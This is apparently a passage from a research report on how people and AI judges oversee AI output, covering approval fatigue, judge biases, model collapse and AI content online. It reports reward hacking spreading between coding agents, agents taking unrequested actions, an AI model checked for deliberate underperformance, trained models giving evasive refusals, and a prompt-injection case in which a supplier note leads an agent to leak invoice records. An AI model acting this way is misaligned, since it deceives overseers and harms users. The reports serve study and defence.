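Approval fatigue occurs when people check requests less carefully as the requests pile up. Much of the evidence comes from what people say and how they set up their tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents that handle users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners who approve request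 after request may be tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than more trusting of the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the developers Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

A proper test would give some people many more requests than others and compare their decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to this. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones.

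Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask". They then received only about 11 approval requests each, but approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw. Including those their rules blocked automatically, this group stopped 40 per cent of unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided on every action.

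So fewer requests did not make people more careful. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. The result is weak evidence against approval fatigue, because the whole session took about 11 minutes, too short to tire anyone much. Some approvals were also reasonable. Of the people who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

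Loss of skill is slower, and the direct evidence for it here is thin. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. The same researchers' experiment provides better, though indirect, evidence. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that programmers whose skills declined would probably catch fewer defects, and that practice at using agents might not make up for it. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and differences between programmers do not show that any individual's skills declined.

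### Designs that helped

Some ways of presenting AI output did improve people's decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved both the tool and the recipient.

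Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log cut it to 33 per cent. They approved the fewest, 24 per cent, when the prompt joined the facts in the log into one statement saying that the attachment came from the raw invoice records and would go to the auditor.

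Most of the improvement came from supplying evidence that the ordinary prompt left out. The benefit of arranging the evidence better is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. The statements came from a separate record of what the agent had done rather than from the agent's own account, which may be why they helped more than the green ticks in the web-agent study. They were always correct in the experiment, but the monitoring software that would have to produce them in practice detected 89 per cent of violations in a separate test.

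Reviewers need more time to read better evidence. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best version of the prompt and 16 with the ordinary one, so a reviewer could handle about 108 requests an hour instead of 221. An organisation that adopts the better prompt without reducing the number of requests could overload its reviewers and lose much of the benefit.

Feedback also seems to help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had performed in fuller tests. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent after it. They did not check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the gain. Editors could get similar feedback from corrections and complaints, though only on errors that somebody noticed.

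Another approach is to send people only the risky cases. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to people, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group blocked 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided on all 18. Microsoft has argued for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who tires, in which safety is highest when the reviewer sees only some of the actions.

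How much human review is needed depends on how well the system picks the cases to send to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful answers.

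In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight web tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others, on websites designed to manipulate users. Hossain and colleagues report that participants avoided manipulation better when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but that oversight also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### Months of daily review

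People in these experiments met faults constantly.

| Experiment | What people checked | How much of it was faulty | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web agent | Half | 54% with either display |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programs from a coding agent | One-third silently, one-third visibly | 39% of silent defects |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests to approve an action | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |
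| Yan | Actions by a personal assistant | 7 in 18 | 40% to 60%, depending on the arrangement |

If one article in 100 contains a serious error, an editor who reads 48 a day will see one about every two days. Vigilance research suggests that the editor would catch a smaller share of these rare errors than the participants did. Planting known errors in the queue, as the Gradient Institute's report recommends, would give reviewers more errors to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, but reviewers of AI output may need to trust it a little less.

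Laboratory results could also be too pessimistic about working editors, who know their subject, can telephone a source and have a reputation to lose. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. None of the four experiments varied the deadline or the share of faulty items, so they can't test the threshold that Romanchuk and Bondar assume.

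Records of real work cover longer periods than experiments do. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues.

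Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Finding out would require counting the faults in code that reviewers approved early and late in the year.

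## Experiments in which AI does the evaluating

An AI judge can read 480 articles in minutes without tiring, so it is an obvious option when human reviewers can't keep up. The companies that build language models began using AI judges early on to train them, and compared the results with those from human raters.

### From human raters to written principles

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's judgements to improve the answers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to users' requests. For about 33,000 other requests, they ranked several outputs from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward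 model, to predict these rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the trained model's outputs to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times its size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, the trained models invented material 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Even in this experiment, software did most of the evaluating, because people ranked a sample of outputs and the reward model scored everything the language model wrote after that.

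In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmfulness with 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, it first offered to help someone get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and rewrote the answer as a refusal. The researchers repeated the cycle up to four times for each request and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

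In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness without human raters. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model. People also wrote the principles and tested the result.

Human testers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human ratings, with little loss of helpfulness. Part of this advantage came from a change in the rating standard. Earlier raters had mistakenly rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the older models had learned to give them. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told people to prefer replies that explained their objection.

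The model also learned to produce what its judge scored highly. When Bai and colleagues trained it for too long, it became overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. They also found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally better. In the larger models, asking for a rewrite without the criticism worked about as well. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites a similar finding, that asking a model to try again can account for gains that researchers had credited to a critic. A fair test of an AI editor therefore needs a comparison group in which the writer gets a second attempt without the editor.

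In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained Google models on either human or AI preferences. They then asked people to compare the models' outputs with those of a baseline trained on neither.

| Outcome, as judged by people | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
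| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training still worked when the AI judge was no larger than the model it was judging. In one experiment the two started out as the same model, and people preferred the trained model's output to the baseline's 66 per cent of the time. So a judge can be useful without being more capable than the model it judges, perhaps because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. But these tests measured which answers people preferred, and someone can prefer a summary without checking its facts.

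### How developers train and judge models now

Developers first used AI feedback to label preferences, then to evaluate finished models, and more recently to score answers against rubrics (written lists of what a good answer contains), according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), discusses AI feedback alongside training with rewards based on results a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. It warns that AI feedback inherits many of the problems of human feedback, and that an AI judge's bias can pass into any model trained on its feedback.

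The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses both methods. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the separate reward model trained on large numbers of human ratings. The same network now writes the answers and judges them against rubrics, and training improves both abilities at once with only a small set of human labels. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring very robust. However, a network that misunderstands a subject may write a wrong answer and then give it a good mark. The human labels would reveal this only if they covered that subject.

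Anthropic has kept more people involved. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the company still pays workers to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and attack the models. But AI does much of the reading. To find out whether Mythos 5 had deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had an earlier model grade 2,440 records of those tests from 0 to 10, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a set threshold. Anthropic found no worrying cases in the final model, though a version trained without the usual safeguards had sometimes considered underperforming on purpose.

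One person therefore reviewed about 0.4 per cent of the records, which saves a lot of work if the grader is good. As with the 480 articles, a researcher would have to check a random sample of the unflagged records to find out what the grader missed. If they read 300 of the other 2,431 records and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that the problem affected fewer than 1 per cent of them, or about 24 records. Anthropic notes that none of these tests was critical to its main safety decisions. It also used an automated audit to assess a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found that it behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

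### Agreement with people, and known biases

The main argument for AI judges is that they often agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Judges did less well on harder questions of correctness in *JudgeBench* (2024), which gave them pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. A judge built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored between 51 and 75 per cent depending on the type of question, while guessing would score about 50. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date, but the gap between judging what people like and judging what is true is still relevant to a newsroom.

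Features unrelated to quality can also change a judge's choice. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two summaries affected which one the judge preferred, especially with smaller models. They therefore asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results, so a judge that always favours the first answer produces a tie. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, according to earlier studies reviewed in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). Reversing the order does not correct this bias.

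*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists further influences, including the emotional tone of an answer and a bandwagon effect, in which judges lean towards what others are said to prefer. It adds that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another's can shift the verdict in either direction. Because of the bandwagon effect, a note that an earlier judge approved the article could sway the next judge in a pipeline with several checks. It is safer to withhold earlier verdicts until each judge has given its own.

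Self-preference is the tendency of a model to favour text it wrote. It is hard to measure because the model's own answer may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this by comparing answers of equal quality. It finds that some judges favour their own text and others mark it down, and that making judges score several separate qualities reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

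Anthropic tested whether its models grade Claude more leniently by giving them identical records of bad behaviour and telling them that either Claude or another company's model was responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient when told it was Claude, while Mythos 5 showed no significant difference. The bias varies even between models from the same developer, so a publisher would need to test for it again whenever it changed the model it uses as a judge.

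### Judges that make the same mistakes

A publisher might hope to cancel out such biases by using several judges. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI judges each miss 20 per cent of false articles, and the publisher releases an article only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, the share of false articles that get through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

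Now suppose that one false article in ten fools all three judges, perhaps because it repeats a popular misconception, and that the judges' errors are otherwise independent. Each judge still misses 20 per cent, but about 101 false articles in 1,000 get through. Adding a fourth judge who is fooled by the same articles would still let just over 100 through.

Real judges seem to be closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. Models did so more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, which suggests choosing a judge from a different developer. More accurate models also did so more often, so better judges might make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

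*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested panels of judges on several collections of human preferences and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. The earlier result may differ because it concerned factual questions rather than preferences, or because models from different companies have become more alike. Either way, the fact that a judge comes from a different company is poor evidence that it makes different mistakes.

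Using a different kind of model as a judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, on scoring work against rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. But an "error" in these studies means a disagreement with human raters, who sometimes disagreed with each other. If a rater made a mistake, two good judges would both differ from the human score, and the researchers would count this as a shared error. The true overlap could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

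### Four AI newsrooms and 50 assignments

Tests of AI judges usually assess one verdict at a time. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) of Texas Tech University tested four whole designs for producing journalism, one of which included a separate AI editor. All four used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same tools for searching the web, extracting pages and assessing sources.

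The first design was a single agent that planned, searched and wrote in one continuous process. The second passed the work through five fixed stages, from analysing the task to formatting the output. The third divided the work among a researcher, a writer and an editor, and the editor could ask for revisions or more information. The fourth repeatedly revised its output until it judged the result satisfactory.

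Each design attempted 50 tasks, ten at each of five levels of difficulty: verifying a claim, summarising a recent event, constructing a timeline, assessing sources, and investigating connections such as conflicts of interest. The 200 runs took place in January 2026 without human intervention. The researchers had worked out reference answers themselves, and software scored the outputs against them by matching keywords and measuring similarity.

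| Design | Average accuracy | Perfect scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, writer and editor | 84.7% | 35 of 50 | 60.5 seconds |
| Five fixed stages | 76.9% | 29 of 50 | 30.0 seconds |
| Single agent | 75.5% | 28 of 50 | 35.5 seconds |
| Self-revising loop | 70.6% | 27 of 50 | 35.0 seconds |

The team with an editor did best but took twice as long as the fastest design. Its advantage was clearest on the harder tasks. It scored 78 per cent on the investigations, compared with 64 per cent for the self-revising loop, and about 12 points more than the other designs on assessing sources. The loop, which approved its own work, came last overall. This fits the idea that a separate editor catches more than a writer checking its own work, even when the same model does both jobs.

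The differences in accuracy could still be due to chance. Kraishan and colleagues report a p value of .066, meaning that if the four designs were equally accurate, differences at least this large would turn up about 7 times in 100. By convention, researchers want fewer than 5. The reported figure may be wrong, because the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a p value of about .02. The researchers also didn't compare the designs task by task, which would have been a more sensitive test because every design did the same 50 tasks. Each design attempted each task only once, and language models often give different answers to the same request, so a second run might have changed the ranking.

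The scoring is a more serious problem for a newsroom because, except on the simplest tasks, it measured how many of the key facts an output contained. An article could include all of them, add a false one and still score well. The experiment also did not test a researcher and writer working without an editor, so the extra accuracy might have come either from dividing up the work or from the second attempt that an editor's comments prompt.

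All 200 runs finished without a technical error, but the systems scored between 71 and 85 per cent, so checking only for failed runs would have missed their shortcomings. Depending on the design, only 0 to 8 per cent of outputs stated explicitly that the system had been unable to establish something.

Kraishan and colleagues also recorded which sources the single agent left out. It consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2, a selection they compare with the rejections of Mr. Gates, the wire editor. The comparison is loose, since Gates was choosing what readers would see, while the agent was choosing evidence for a question someone had set. But Gates's reasons are known because he wrote them on the rejected copy. The software behind the other three designs did not log the sources they consulted and dropped, so a human supervisor could not have reviewed those choices.

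### Models trained on the output of models

Published articles may later be used to train new models, so an error or omission that no judge catches can return to the start of the pipeline. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines model collapse as the progressive loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Models usually lose rare material first.

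Suppose 10 in every 1,000 articles about a medicine mention a rare side effect. A model trained on them favours common wording and mentions the side effect 80 per cent as often, in 8 articles per 1,000. If each later model is trained only on the previous one's articles and the same drop recurs, the second model mentions it in 6.4 articles per 1,000, the third in 5.1 and the tenth in about 1. This can happen without any article containing a false statement, so an editor checking them one at a time would find nothing to correct.

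Adding human writing to each round changes the outcome. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the mixture as

training data = α × human data + (1 − α) × output of the latest model,

where α is the human share. In the example, if half of each training set is human writing, mentions of the side effect settle at about 6.7 per 1,000 instead of continuing to fall. With a tenth, they settle at about 2.9. Human data stops the slide in this simple case, but the proportion determines how much is lost before it stops.

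Researchers agree that training only on model output harms the model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case, and reports that adding to a store of human data in each round, instead of replacing it, reduces the damage. Researchers disagree about how fully this protects the model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises proofs that accumulating data keeps errors bounded, an argument that it only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when human and model data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the example where a tenth of the data is human, the model is stable but has lost more than two-thirds of the mentions.

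Changes to training can also delay model collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports a method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-generated. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

Developers nevertheless deliberately train on model-written text. Anthropic's training data for Mythos 5, which it described as its most capable model to date, included synthetic data from other models. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. These practices are compatible because the effect of model-written text depends on which text is selected. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text, such text remains useful for training when something can verify it or label it as correct.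 Most such remedies assume that the developer controls the loop or knows which text came from a model, but a developer collecting pages from the open web often has neither that control nor that knowledge.

### Text that passes from model to model

Information can also be lost within a single article if one agent summarises a source, a second writes from the summary and a third shortens the result. Small losses add up over many steps, just as small error rates do. A qualification such as "as a precaution" is particularly easy to lose, because the sentence still reads well without it. A judge that sees only the final version can't tell that anything is missing.

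The experiments give a mixed picture of how serious this is. In *Robo-Reporters*, the design that passed its work through five stages scored about the same as the single agent, so the extra stages did no visible harm there. An experiment by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, described below, found that handing over a task through written notes mostly kept cheating from spreading. An agent that had seen another one cheat often cheated on its next task, but a fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes mostly did not.

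### Cheating that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what agents learn from each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty automatic test. The agent could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or pass by a method its instructions forbade, which Vaid counted as cheating.

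On the main model, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of each member's earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. The cause was a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

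Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Responses varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

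One experiment added an AI reviewer that read the code. It was very accurate and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Rejecting bad work did not stop other agents from imitating it, which suggests that publishers should keep rejected drafts where writing agents can't read them.

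Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was included saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat also supplied a method, because every correct solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was the only example of code that passed. The fact that correct solutions could not pass limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. In most newsrooms an accurate article can pass the check, so agents would have less to gain from copying a bad one. They would have more to gain if the check rewarded something at odds with accuracy, such as a minimum number of quotations in a story that has no one to quote.

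The cheating carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, so restarting agents between tasks may remove most of the effect.

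Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where the 64 planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

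Warnings helped most when they came before approval. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent still copied one marked as accepted in the record. In the networks, cheating was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results show how cheating can spread but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

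### When a second model is a real check

A second model helps most when it has evidence that the writer lacked or failed to use. In the boil-water story, a judge given the company's notice can detect that "contaminated" is wrong. A judge given only the draft has to rely on whether the sentence sounds plausible, and a model from another developer would probably rate it plausible too. The judge can get evidence to check the text against by running a program, searching a database or retrieving the original document. The strongest check of this kind is a proof checker, which verifies each step of a proof. If both models rely only on their training, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

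A publisher can measure whether a particular judge has different blind spots from the writing model. The method in *Reward Engine* is to test an AI judge on counterexamples before using it, repair the faults, rerun all the earlier cases to check that the repair broke nothing, and then leave the judge unchanged while it is in use. The result depends on which errors the test includes. Suppose a judge catches 45 of 50 errors that an editor invented and inserted, but only 20 of 50 that the writing model made itself. The lower figure is the better guide to what will reach readers, because invented errors need not fall in the blind spots that the judge and the writing model share. The 50 real errors should come from drafts that people checked in full, since errors found after the judge approved an article are all ones it missed.

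Agreement between judges is less trustworthy than disagreement because two judges that both approve an article may share a misconception. If one approves a factual claim and the other rejects it, at least one must be wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges known to make the same errors. An editor with time to review 48 articles a day could start with those on which the judges disagree, then spend the remaining time on a random sample of those they both approved.

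## Measurements of deployed systems

Experiments with planted errors measure how well a person or an AI judge checks an item, but not how much AI-made material people publish, how much of it people see or hear, or how often anyone checks an agent's work outside a laboratory. Counts of web pages and songs give some idea of volume and audience, and usage records from coding tools give some idea of how people supervise agents.

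### AI-written pages on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies the open web roughly once a month. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

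Counts like this depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns more typical of AI writing than of human writing. Detectors flag some human writing as AI-written and miss some AI writing. The main one in this study, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text on the web, and 28.5 per cent of early pages that mixed English with another language. It also missed more than a quarter of the fully AI-written English texts in a standard test set, and nearly two-thirds of the non-English ones in another.

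Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a detector flags 27 per cent of all pages, and is known to flag 4.5 per cent of human-written pages and 72 per cent of AI-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is then (27 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or one-third. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation, with a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their margin of error is narrow, from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, but their detection rates come from test texts written by older models. If text from newer models is harder to detect, the true share is higher than they estimate.

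Adjusting for a detector's error rates can correct an estimate of how many texts are AI-generated, but it cannot establish whether a particular text is. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports a much lower figure from the same archive and detector. It found significant signs of AI in 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 33 per cent. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but a correction would raise its figure only to about 13 per cent, assuming the detection rate used above and false alarms on 1 per cent of human-written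 pages.

More of the gap probably comes from how each team set the detector. Pew Research Center chose a threshold that matched a commercial version of the detector, and at that threshold only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT were flagged. A threshold with so few false positives probably also misses more text that has been lightly edited. The two versions agreed on 96 per cent of pages, but high agreement is expected when both label most pages human. Visokay and colleagues left the same company's newer commercial detector out of their estimate because it missed many of the same texts as the open one.

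AI's share of recent material is higher. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English articles and listicles through three detectors and found that about half of new ones since early 2025 were written mainly by AI. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a much higher 2022 estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026.

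| Source of the estimate | Pages counted | AI share | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |
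| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and listicles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% | None reported |

The steady AI share of new articles is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found in the AI share of the whole web. If publishers replaced a fifth of all pages each year and AI wrote half of the replacements, the AI share would climb by 10 percentage points in the first year, but by only about 5 points a year once it reached 24 per cent, because AI would already have written some of the pages being replaced. If both counts are right, something besides new articles must be changing. For example, small businesses may be using AI to write their product pages or to rewrite old pages.

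Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites into tiers by PageRank, Google's link-based score. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier, about 900 sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. In the lowest tier, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, it appeared on 27.5 per cent. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79 per cent of the growth since 2021. Throughout the period, the top tier held about 4 per cent of pages but 30 per cent of the total PageRank score. A reader who follows links at random, as PageRank assumes, would therefore encounter less AI text than the overall share of pages containing it suggests.

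The number of links to a site is only a rough measure of its readership. A poorly linked site may get visitors from search engines, and a small local newspaper can matter a lot in its own town. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI in about 9 per cent, mostly at small local outlets. The pattern also doesn't mean that AI text keeps a site obscure, since a one-person business may have few links and use AI because it has no writer.

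### Deezer's uploads and its listeners

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the French music streaming service Deezer that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer received about 10,000 such tracks a day in January 2025, when it introduced its detection tool, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

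Listening to 90,000 three-minute tracks would take 4,500 hours, or more than 560 people listening for eight hours each. Deezer uses software instead. It explains in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that music generators leave traces in the sound that listeners usually can't hear but a program can detect. Deezer estimates that its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. These are Deezer's own figures for a product it sells, and the tool is probably less accurate on music from unfamiliar generators. Even a much larger error, however, would leave a wide gap between uploads and streams.

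Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. Deezer withholds royalties for the fraudulent streams it detects. If AI tracks have 2 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, genuine streams of AI tracks make up about 0.3 per cent of the total.

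Making a song cheaply does not bring it an audience. Poor sound is an unlikely explanation, because 97 per cent of people in a survey that Deezer commissioned could not tell two AI songs from one human song in a blind test. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, listeners did worse than chance, since random guessing would succeed one time in eight. They may have assumed that all three were human.

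Deezer's own filtering explains at least part of the result. The company excludes the AI tracks it detects from automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. Deezer attributes the low share of listening to this policy, which it says drastically limits the tracks' reach. The gap between half of uploads and 1 to 3 per cent of streams therefore shows what happens when a platform does not promote AI music, and is weaker evidence that listeners would reject the music if they came across it.

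AI bands on Spotify draw millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). The creators of one such band, the Velvet Sundown, also distributed AI-generated photos of its imaginary musicians, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026). Deezer reports that 43 per cent of people who switched to it from another service had AI tracks in their playlists. A single track would presumably be enough to count, so this figure doesn't measure how much AI music they listened to.

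The AI share of streams on Deezer was only about 0.5 per cent in late 2025 and has since grown despite the filter. The company could separate its listeners' tastes from the effect of its own policy by recommending a random sample of AI tracks on the same terms as new human ones. New human songs are a fairer comparison than the whole catalogue because most of them presumably find few listeners too.

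### How programmers supervise a coding agent

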